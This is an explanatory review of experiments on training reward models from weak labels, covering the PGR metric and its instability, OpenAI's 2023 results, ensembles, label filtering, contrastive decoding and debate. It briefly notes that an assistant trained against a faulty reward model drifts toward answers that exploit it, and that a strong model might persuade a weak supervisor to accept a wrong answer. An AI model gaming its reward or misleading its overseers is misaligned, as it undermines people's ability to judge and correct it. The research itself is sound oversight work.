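# Training Reward Models with Weak Labels or None: What Experiments Since 2024 Show

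## What is the reward modeling gap, and how is it measured?

A capable AI model trained on labels from a less capable one can become more accurate than the model that did the labeling. OpenAI researchers named this somewhat surprising effect weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. They studied it as a small-scale stand-in for the problem of training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge. The effect was strong on ordinary language tasks but weak on reward modeling, the task of predicting which of two answers people prefer. That weakness matters because developers use reward modeling to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

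The reward modeling gap is the difference in accuracy between a reward model trained on weak labels and the same model trained on gold labels, which the experiment treats as correct. Researchers have tried to shrink it with better weak labels and with labels that the strong model produces for itself.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

An assistant such as ChatGPT starts as a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text. To make it helpful, developers need a signal of what makes an answer good, and for most requests nobody can write that down as a formula. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human comparisons as the proxy developers use instead.

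Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person has marked as better. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old would understand. Answer A talks about sunlight bouncing around in the air, and answer B gives the equation for Rayleigh scattering. The labeler picks A. The label records only that choice, not how much better A was or why.

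A reward model turns many such choices into scores. Engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally produces the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The model processes the prompt with answer A and outputs a score r(A), then does the same for B. What connects the scores to the labeler's choice is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^r, a line of algebra gives

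P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

Training then minimizes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In the second case, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

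Once trained, the reward model takes the labeler's place. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn this environment from data. No one reads most of these answers, so if the reward model has a consistent fault, training will push the assistant toward answers that exploit it.

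### Weak supervisor, strong student, strong ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human labeler. They split the preference data in half and trained the small model, called the weak supervisor, on the first half with the human labels. It then produced a probability for every pair in the second half. If it scores answer A 0.4 points above answer B, its label for that pair is 0.60 in favor of A, a soft label rather than a plain "A is better".

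Next they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those soft labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the human labels. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with flawless supervision. Finally, they tested all three models against human labels.

It is not obvious that the student should beat its supervisor, because the training objective favors perfect imitation, mistakes included. The student's loss on one pair is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where q is the weak label and p is the student's prediction, and this is smallest when p equals q. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should end up exactly as good as the supervisor. In practice, the data is limited, and the large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The hope is that the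 intended task is salient to the model, meaning that the relevant concept stands out among the features it has learned, and that the supervisor's particular mistakes are harder to fit. The weak labels then only have to elicit a skill the model already has.

### Performance gap recovered

To put results from different tasks on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

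PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% for a student that only matches its supervisor and 100% for one that reaches the ceiling. If the weak supervisor has 60% accuracy, the student 62% and the ceiling is 70%, the student has gained 2 of a possible 10 points, so PGR is 20%. The reward modeling gap is the ceiling minus the student's accuracy, or 8 points.

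If the weak supervisor instead scores 69.8% and the ceiling is still 70%, the gap is only 0.2 points. A student that scores 69.9% has recovered half of it, for a PGR of 50%. Because the gap is so small, a half-point measurement error moves PGR by 250 percentage points, to 300% if the student is measured at 70.4% or to −200% if it is measured at 69.4%.

And half a point is not much noise. For a model with about 70% accuracy on 2,000 test pairs, the standard error from the choice of test pairs alone is about one point. (The three models usually answer the same pairs, so some of that cancels in the subtraction, but not all of it.)

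This happens in published work. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on public preference data and report a PGR of 1537.5% for one method and −1315.4% for another, both from accuracies averaged over three training runs. The first figure would result if the student beat its supervisor by 1.23 points and the ceiling beat the supervisor by 0.08. It does not mean the method is fifteen times better than perfect supervision. Le and colleagues also report the raw gain in accuracy, which is the sensible remedy.

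PGR is not meaningful when the weak model beats the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports such a case on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, where the weak supervisor reached 89.4% and the strong model trained on gold labels reached 89.1%. A student at 90% would have beaten both but had a PGR of −200%, so the paper treats the measure as invalid there. Tasks that are too easy cause a similar but milder problem, because they leave no gap to recover. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models on 25 language datasets, it set four aside because all three models were nearly perfect.

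Burns and Izmailov (2024), in *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk about the OpenAI paper, were asked about PGR values above 100% and attributed them mostly to random noise. PGR is still useful because a student's accuracy of 68% might be excellent or poor depending on its supervisor and its ceiling, and averaging over dozens of model pairs requires a common scale. However, PGR needs to be reported with the raw accuracies, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling needs to be at least several points.

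### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and tested three kinds of task. In the paper, "GPT-2-level" means a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself. The results below are for training on weak labels without any added techniques.

| Task | Data | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
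|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 22 public datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Positions from the site Lichess, with one best move to find | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | OpenAI's own comparisons of assistant answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly flat |

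On reward modeling, then, the students did beat their supervisors, but about nine tenths of the gap stayed open.

In the conference version of their paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) plotted reward modeling accuracy on a scale from 60% to 72%, so the smallest supervisor and the largest ceiling were at most about 12 points apart. Recovering a tenth of that gap would add little more than one point of accuracy. The gap was much larger on language tasks. In their example, a GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4 trained on gold labels scored about 90%, so recovering half the gap would add 14 points.

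The 10% figure is probably not an artifact of the kind described above, despite the narrow range. With a gap of 10 points, half a point of noise moves PGR by only 5 percentage points, and the low values recurred across many pairs of models. The individual numbers are less reliable for pairs close in size.

### Three attempted remedies

The most successful remedy on language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. It mixes the student's own opinion into the training target:

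loss = (1 − α) · CE(prediction, weak label) + α · CE(prediction, rounded prediction).

CE is the cross-entropy, the same loss as in plain training, and the rounded prediction is the student's current output rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding cutoff is adjusted so that half of each batch rounds to 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student currently predicts 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the effective target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Plain training would pull the prediction toward 0.3, but with this target the student can keep confidently disagreeing with the weak label.

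This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Model size seems to matter a lot. EleutherAI, using a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, found only weak evidence of any benefit. The method failed on reward modeling. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", and Burns and Izmailov repeated the point in their talk, but neither source gives a figure.

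Bootstrapping did no better on reward modeling. In this method, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strong student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes. This helped substantially on chess, where the table shows that PGR was decent for small steps in model size and poor for large ones. On reward modeling, PGR was about equally low whatever the size of the step, so smaller steps offered no advantage, and preliminary experiments found no improvement.

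Generative finetuning did help. Before training the strong model on preferences, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. They used every candidate answer, including those that labelers had ranked worst, and discarded the rankings, so this step should not have revealed which answers people preferred. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ceiling model the same extra step, and its accuracy rose too.

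Two caveats apply. First, some of the answers came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned things about good answers that a weak supervisor could not have taught it. Second, when the gap is 10 points or less, an extra 10 to 20 points of PGR amounts to at most one or two points of accuracy. The paper also mentions a total PGR of 30 to 40%, which seems close to the results on the language tasks, but reaching it requires stopping training when accuracy on gold labels peaks. This is impossible without the gold labels, and Burns and colleagues themselves call it cheating.

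### Why reward modeling did worse

The paper lists the difference between reward modeling and language tasks as an open question. In the talk, Burns and Izmailov said they had some ideas about the difference but did not really understand it. There are several possible explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Of the proposed explanations, only salience has an experiment behind it. Base models learn from text that contains plenty of facts and arguments but seldom two replies to the same request with a verdict on which is better. Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not represent this comparison prominently, which would leave weak labels little to elicit. The gain from generative finetuning fits this explanation, since that step trains the model on relevant conversations without adding labels. The failure of the confidence loss also fits, since reinforcing the student's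 own predictions helps only if they are good. But the gain from finetuning was modest, and the possible leak from stronger models makes it harder to interpret.

Overfitting to the supervisor's errors contributes to the reward modeling gap but does not seem to be its main cause. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the ChatGPT data often rose and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data. The same thing happened on language tasks, where stopping training at the best point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 on reward modeling. If overfitting were the main cause of the gap, stopping early should have helped more on reward modeling than on language tasks.

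The kind of error may matter more than the amount. Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels for the language tasks, equally accurate but with mistakes in different places. Random mistakes did little harm, because a student cannot learn to predict them and they average out. The student quickly learned mistakes that followed an easy rule, such as getting the longest examples wrong. In the extreme case, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into the prompt, and PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero. A small reward model might well make easily learned mistakes, such as favoring longer answers, but Burns and colleagues did not run this test on the preference data.

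The human labels probably also account for much of the low ceiling of around 70%. *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material for Lambert's textbook, lists ways that human preferences differ from a fixed score: they drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have several dimensions that the label reduces to one. Chess puzzles are built to have a single correct move, but two careful people can disagree about a chatbot's answer. A model that agreed perfectly with one of them would still lose points wherever the other's labels differed.

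Label noise accounts less well for the low PGR. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 100% scores 75%, one with 90% scores 70%, and one with 70% scores 60%. The difference between any two models' scores shrinks by half, but PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so it stays the same. Random noise in the test labels therefore makes PGR harder to measure but doesn't lower it. The effect of noise in the training labels is less clear, because it can hurt the supervisor and the ceiling by different amounts.

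Non-random noise, however, could seriously distort the measured gap. If OpenAI's labelers shared a habit, such as preferring a certain format, the ceiling model would learn it from thousands of gold labels and score higher on the test as a result. The student could learn the habit only if the weak supervisor had picked it up. Part of the gap might then reflect the labelers' habits, and the student might judge answers better than its score suggests. This is speculation, but the experiment can't rule it out, because human labels are used both to train the ceiling model and to score the test.

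Outsiders cannot check these results on the original data, because the comparisons were a proprietary mixture that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Later studies use public preference datasets instead, and at least one of these has also proved difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on public chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 23%.

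## Do several weak supervisors, or cleaner weak labels, close the gap?

The most direct way to shrink the reward modeling gap would be to improve the weak labels. Researchers have tried combining the judgments of several weak supervisors, and removing or repairing the least trustworthy labels from a single supervisor. Both approaches have raised accuracy by a few points on question answering, and filtering has raised it by more on math problems. But none of these studies trained a strong reward model on the improved labels, so their implications for reward modeling are partly inferred.

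### What voting can and cannot fix

Suppose three weak supervisors each pick the better answer 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 21.6% of pairs (0.6³), and exactly two are right on 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five supervisors the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with enough of them its accuracy approaches 100%. By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy on pairs so hard that each supervisor is right only 40% of the time, because a majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time.

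Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that every supervisor favors long answers, and that this bias makes them all choose wrongly on 20% of pairs. On the other 80%, each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, so each one's overall accuracy is still 60%.

| Supervisors voting | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, shared bias | Share of remaining errors due to the bias |
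|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 67.5% | 62% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 71.7% | 71% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The biased group improves faster at first because its members are better on the remaining pairs, but it can never pass 80%. The last column is worrying because voting removes random mistakes, which did the student little harm in Burns and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, but leaves the mistakes that follow an easy rule, which the student learned quickly. A vote could therefore improve the labels' accuracy much more than it helps the student.

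An ensemble needs supervisors that make mistakes on different examples. That variety can come from boosting, different random seeds or training data, debate transcripts, or unsupervised probes of a model's activations.

### Boosting: EnsemW2S

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, created the differences deliberately. They adapted AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s that trains classifiers one after another and makes each new one concentrate on the examples its predecessors got wrong. Their supervisors write out answers, so they applied the idea to tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text. The procedure needs a set of questions with gold answers:

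1. Give every answer token the same weight, and record ε₀, the share of tokens that the weak model gets wrong before any finetuning.
2. Draw tokens at random in proportion to their weights, and finetune a copy of the weak model on those tokens only.
3. Add up the weights of the tokens this copy still gets wrong, and call the sum ε. If ε is no lower than ε₀, stop.
4. Give the copy a voting weight α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)).
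5. Multiply the weight of each token it got wrong by e^α, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.

Ordinary AdaBoost uses only the first term of α, which is positive only for a classifier that is right more than half the time. That accuracy is hard to reach when choosing among thousands of tokens, so the second term makes α positive whenever the error rate is lower than the model's was before finetuning. If ε₀ is 0.6 and ε is 0.4, α is about 0.81, and the weight of the tokens this copy got wrong, relative to the others, grows by a factor of 2.25 in the next round.

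The copies (at most five) then label each new question by writing one answer together. At each step, the algorithm adds the copies' next-token probabilities, weighted by α, and draws the next token from the total. On multiple-choice questions, it picks the option closest to the resulting answer. The strong student trains on these labels.

The main experiments used 3-billion-parameter experts and a 7-billion-parameter student, all from the Qwen2.5 family, on three multiple-choice question sets. In the table, PGR is calculated from the accuracies, with the single expert as the baseline for both students.

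| Test | One expert | Ensemble | Student of one expert | Student of ensemble | Ceiling | PGR, one expert → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 51% → 87% |
| QuaRTz (cause and effect) | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 49% → 91% |
| Math-MC (math) | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 28% → 79% |

The students gained only 2 to 3 points, which produced a large jump in PGR because the gaps are just 4 to 8 points wide. On a harder version of ARC, where the experts were trained on easy questions and the test used difficult ones, the ensemble added 1.3 points and raised PGR from 29% to 45%.

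These students also had an advantage over OpenAI's, because they trained on the experts' gold-labeled half of the data as well as the weak labels. A student that trained on the gold half alone scored 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9% on the three tests, so the single expert's labels added nothing on Math-MC. Agrawal and colleagues left out the gold labels in a separate experiment with the older Pythia models. On QuaRTz, a 1-billion-parameter supervisor scored 62.1%. A 2.8-billion-parameter student scored 61.5% when trained on that supervisor's labels and 64.0% when trained on the ensemble's, against a ceiling of 73.3%. The ensemble therefore raised PGR from about −5% to 17%, which leaves most of the gap open.

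Simply adding supervisors did not help. When the researchers gave five 3-billion-parameter models equal votes, accuracy fell from the first model's 81.3% to 76.0% on QuaRTz and from 61.7% to 56.3% on Math-MC. Each QuaRTz question has two options, so five models as accurate as the first, with independent errors, would have reached 95% by majority vote.

The paper uses no preference data and leaves reward modeling to future work. Boosting would be easy to apply there, since AdaBoost was designed for tasks like picking one of two answers. But it needs gold labels to find the mistakes, and Agrawal and colleagues note that AdaBoost can perform poorly on noisy data because it keeps adding weight to examples it cannot fit. If reward models stop near 70% largely because people disagree, many of those examples would be pairs with disputed labels, and later rounds would train mostly on them.

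### Weighting supervisors without gold labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied supervisors that have to label unfamiliar data. In the first test, a weak image classifier labeled pictures degraded in ways such as blur, noise and fog, and a stronger classifier learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, the stronger classifier ended up worse than its supervisor. Weak models that were about equally good on familiar data also differed much more from one another on unfamiliar data, so the choice of supervisor mattered.

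Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each supervisor while the student trains. It starts with several weak models, usually identical except for the random seed. The student first trains only on examples that all of them label the same way, with equal weight on each supervisor. Training then moves to the full data and alternates between adjusting the student toward the weighted average of the weak labels and shifting weight toward the supervisors whose labels have high probability under the student. If the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, a supervisor that chose A incurs a loss of 0.22 on that example and one that chose B a loss of 1.61, so weight shifts toward the first.

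The method thus uses agreement with the student as a proxy for accuracy. This works if the student agrees most with the best supervisor after the first phase. In the image experiments it usually did, and the most accurate weak model typically ended up with the largest weight. The method does not protect against a bias that all the supervisors share. If they all favor long answers, it treats the pairs they mislabel for that reason as easy, and the student learns from those pairs first.

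RAVEN seems to be mainly a way of choosing a supervisor. On three image datasets, its average accuracy was 52.0%, against 51.7% for a student trained by the single best supervisor, which Jeon and colleagues identified with gold labels. Choosing well can still help a lot. When Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the supervisor scored 68.2%, a student trained by one supervisor 68.6%, RAVEN 71.1% and the ceiling 72.2%. RAVEN thus raised PGR from 11% to 75%. Across all the text classification tests with unfamiliar data, Jeon and colleagues report a 57% improvement in PGR over the best alternative, but RAVEN's average lead in accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points.

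The paper also has an experiment on preferences. The researchers trained three half-billion-parameter reward models on the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They then used these weak models to score the answers in pairs about harmlessness, and labeled the answer with the higher combined score as the preferred one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on the relabeled pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

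DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Its loss multiplies both changes by the same constant. The weights on the three supervisors do not appear in that loss, so training could not adjust them. Jeon and colleagues therefore replaced the constant with a separate multiplier for each answer, equal to the probability that the combined reward models assign to it (for example, 0.7 and 0.3).

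They measured success by win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained assistant's answer to the answer the same model gave before DPO. PGR is in parentheses.

| Supervisors trained on → pairs they labeled | Weak model | One supervisor | Equal average of three | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.4% (22%) | 62.7% (41%) | 64.0% (59%) | 67.0% |
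| Summaries → human-like conversation | 57.5% | 67.9% (41%) | 68.1% (42%) | 70.4% (50%) | 83.0% |
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.5% (23%) | 61.4% (22%) | 63.6% (53%) | 67.0% |

RAVEN came first in every row, but the margins are small. In the first row, it beat the equal average by 1.3 points, while the standard error of each win rate on the 1,000-example harmlessness test is about 1.5 points. In the last row, where the supervisors labeled familiar data, averaging three of them was no better than using one. This is unsurprising because the supervisors differ only in their random seed, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that seeds capture the diversity of human annotators.

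In this experiment, the weak reward models relabel the pairs and the strong model learns to write answers, so there is no strong reward model. A model trained with DPO still implicitly scores each answer by how much more likely it makes that answer than the starting model did. The researchers could have checked how often this score ranks human-labeled pairs correctly, but they report only win rates, so it is still unknown whether the strong model predicts preferences better than its supervisors.

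### Filtering and relabeling one supervisor's labels

A developer with a single supervisor can still try to discard or change the labels most likely to be wrong. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained students on eight reasoning and question-answering datasets and got the best results when they kept only the correct weak labels. But they used gold labels to identify the correct ones, and in practice a developer would have to find the bad labels without them.

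EleutherAI tried several ways to close the gap in its replication with open models, and almost all of them failed. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the strong model's internal activations as input, to predict the weak labels. They hoped that such a simple classifier would learn the main pattern in the labels and miss the supervisor's quirks. They then tested three methods: dropping the 10% of examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak labels, replacing all the labels with the probe's predictions, and using the probe in place of the student. All three did worse overall than plain training on the weak labels.

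Changes to the loss achieved little more. One variant of OpenAI's confidence loss mixed in the student's own prediction without rounding it, and another approach skipped examples on which the student was already confident. Neither convincingly beat plain training. OpenAI's original version had a small average gain (p = 0.135) and better results on 16 of 21 datasets, which is weak evidence in its favor.

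Relabeling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels did not consistently help either. Zhou and colleagues found that this made the student worse, which they attribute to overconfidence, with each round reinforcing what the model already predicts and making the data less varied.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. It calculated PGR from ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so its values can't be compared directly with those based on accuracy. Its conclusions are about ordinary language tasks, and for reward modeling it only cites OpenAI's result.

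Filtering worked much better on math problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The weak model answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. The most frequent answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten answers is the confidence. In the first stage, the strong model trains only on questions whose confidence passes a threshold.

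Strict thresholds make the labels more accurate but leave easier questions. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, filtering reduced the average difficulty of the training questions from 3.48 to as low as 2.66 on a five-level scale. So in the second stage, the newly trained student answers each discarded question ten times. Its confident answers are added to the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model is trained on everything. In one configuration on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.5% when the student's answers were filtered this way, but fell to 78.8% when they were not. That may explain why relabeling failed elsewhere, since neither EleutherAI nor Zhou and colleagues filtered the student's new labels in those tests.

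PGR is again in parentheses.

| Task and models | Weak model | Plain student | First stage | Both stages | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B → 70B | 74.8% | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) | 80.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B → 70B | 23.8% | 27.2% (36%) | 34.4% (113%) | 35.2% (121%) | 33.2% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek 7B → 67B | 48.4% | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) | 75.7% |
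| MATH, DeepSeek 7B → 67B | 11.4% | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) | 19.6% |

Gains of 5 to 10 points are large even without converting them to PGR, but they are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many threshold settings, chosen by accuracy on the test set. Accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 70% was best for the first stage in the first three rows, but in the fourth it gave 16.4%, slightly worse than no filtering. With Llama on MATH, keeping only unanimous answers gave 22.6%, below the weak model's accuracy. A developer without gold labels would have to guess the threshold. The result also held on a larger test set, where the best DeepSeek student for MATH scored 20.9% against a ceiling of 20.1%, a PGR of 107%.

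I would expect much less from this method on preference pairs.

Wrong answers to a math problem tend to scatter over many different numbers, so ten attempts that agree are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence for a preference pair, which has only one wrong choice, because a supervisor biased toward long answers will pick the longer one every time, even when it is worse. Shi and colleagues used no preference data. Their closest test was SciQ, a set of science questions recast as a classification task, where they took confidence from the supervisor's output scores instead of repeated answers. With a supervisor at 83.8% and a ceiling of 93.5%, the plain student reached 88.6% and the two-stage student 89.7%, so the gain from two-stage training shrank to about one point.

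### Contrastive decoding

Another option is to change how the supervisor writes its answers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses two versions of a weak assistant, one from before preference training and one from after it. The difference between them should reflect what the preference training taught. For each next token, the method calculates

score = (1 − α) · log(p_after / p_before) + α · log p_after,

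where p_after and p_before are the probabilities from the two versions, and it picks the token with the highest score. (It first excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which keeps out nonsense.) Suppose one word has a probability of 0.4 in both versions, while another rose from 0.1 to 0.3. With α at 0.5, the scores are −0.46 and −0.05. The second word wins, although the trained version on its own would have favored the first.

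The strong model first imitates the resulting answers, then trains with DPO on pairs where the contrastive answer is the preferred one and the strong model's own answer is the rejected one. Nobody checks that the contrastive answer is better. The paper relies on a mathematical argument that the contrastive answer should score higher on average by the weak model's implicit standard.

The contrastive method produces large gains. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model and adjusts for length, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant started with a win rate of 32.3%. Training it to imitate the ordinary answers of a trained 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 33.0%, while using the contrastive method instead raised it to 43.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, the figures were 28.1%, 28.7% and 38.3%. The methods ranked the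 same when GPT-5 was the judge and when human raters judged answers to a tenth of the prompts. The paper doesn't train a strong model on gold labels to serve as a ceiling, so it has no PGR.

This experiment does use preference data, but it starts from a reward model that already works. To train the weak assistant, which has 3 billion parameters, the researchers had it write five answers to each prompt and used a larger, existing reward model with 8 billion parameters to pick the best and the worst. The study therefore shows how to pass preferences from a small assistant to a larger one, but leaves open how to get a good reward model from weak labels.

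### How much carries over to reward modeling

Only the RAVEN and contrastive experiments clearly involved preference pairs, and both trained assistants and counted their wins. The likely benefit for reward models is best estimated from the classification results, where better labels typically added one to three points. On OpenAI's preference data, with a gap of perhaps 10 points and a PGR of about 10%, a similar gain would raise PGR to between 20% and 40%, which would be real progress but would leave most of the gap.

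Even this estimate assumes that weak reward models make the same kinds of mistakes as weak models do on science questions. If their mistakes come mostly from shared biases, such as favoring long or confidently worded answers, voting, agreement-based weighting and confidence filters would all tend to preserve those mistakes. A direct test would be to train the weak reward models on different kinds of preference data, train a strong reward model on their combined labels, and report the strong model's accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is shorter.

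## Does help from the strong model improve a weak supervisor's labels?

Voting and filtering use judgments the weak supervisors have already made, so they cannot add knowledge that every supervisor lacks. The strong model may have that knowledge, so in several studies it supplies arguments while the weak supervisor makes the final decision. On question answering, this raised the student's accuracy by about one point. On preference pairs, one apparent success comes from a test where every model scored about 50%, and a separate comparison found that debates made the labels worse.

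The strong model could persuade the supervisor to accept a wrong answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safeguard against this in 2018. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a judge, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

### Supervisors trained on debate transcripts

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added debate to OpenAI's setup. Their supervisors were copies of Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the debaters and the student were copies of Qwen-14B. The procedure has four steps:

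1. Take a question with a proposed answer, and have two copies of Qwen-14B debate whether the answer is correct. One makes its case, the other argues the opposite and lists flaws in that case, and the first replies.
2. Append the transcript to the question and finetune Qwen-7B on the result, using gold labels. Do this four times with fresh debates, which produces four supervisors.
3. Have each supervisor label the other half of the data with the help of its own debates, and average the four probabilities into one soft label.
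4. Train Qwen-14B on the soft labels.

Unlike a judge that is only prompted, the supervisors are trained on transcripts paired with gold labels, so they can learn how much weight to give the arguments.

The paper's own example shows how little argument these debates can contain. The question is what people use to lift scrap iron and auto parts, and the proposed answer, electromagnets, is correct. The opposing debater claims that electromagnets are too weak for heavy objects. The other debater replies only that they do lift magnetic materials, so the opponent is wrong. Lang and colleagues call this convincing, but a supervisor that didn't know the answer would have little reason to believe either side.

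The table gives the student's accuracy, with PGR in parentheses. The three middle columns all use debate transcripts.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Plain student | One supervisor | Four supervisors, same debates | Four supervisors, different debates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% (44%) | 91.7% (50%) | 91.8% (53%) | 92.6% (76%) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% (51%) | 88.2% (56%) | 88.3% (59%) | 88.7% (69%) | 89.9% |
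| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 87.5% | 88.2% (30%) | 88.4% (39%) | 88.4% (39%) | 88.8% (57%) | 89.8% |
| Anthropic HH (preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% (35%) | 49.5% (35%) | 49.7% (45%) | 50.2% (70%) | 50.8% |

On the three question-answering tasks, using transcripts with a single supervisor added only 0.2 points to the plain student's accuracy. Four supervisors that shared the same debates and differed only in their finetuning seed did little better. Giving each supervisor its own debates added another 0.4 to 0.8 points, so most of the gain seems to depend on variety among the transcripts.

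Overall, the method beat plain training by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.9 points, so no single comparison is conclusive, though all of them favor the method. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each label requires four debates of three turns. Using more than four supervisors made little difference, and debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to Qwen-14B's trouble with long transcripts.

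Lang and colleagues also tried two other forms of assistance. In consultancy, a single copy of the strong model argues for an answer chosen at random. In market-making, it argues against whichever answer the unaided supervisor would choose. The resulting students scored 91.5% and 91.6% on SciQ, and both fell slightly below the plain student on BoolQ. The researchers conclude that debate is the better way to extract reliable information. However, they compare these students with the full debate ensemble of four supervisors, and they do not specify whether consultancy and market-making also used four. If each used only one, the fair comparison on SciQ is with the single debate supervisor's 91.7%, which nearly eliminates debate's advantage.

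### A preference result at chance level

On Anthropic HH, the only preference dataset of the four, the debate method scored 0.2 points above chance. Its PGR was 70%, far above OpenAI's 10%, but the weak supervisor scored 48.8% and the ceiling 50.8%, so random guessing, at 50%, would have a PGR of 60%. The plain student scored below 50%.

PGR is always unstable when the gap is small, but the more basic problem here is that the ceiling model learned almost nothing about which answers people prefer, even with gold labels. It did not demonstrate any skill that better weak labels could elicit, so the 70% is not evidence about reward modeling in either direction.

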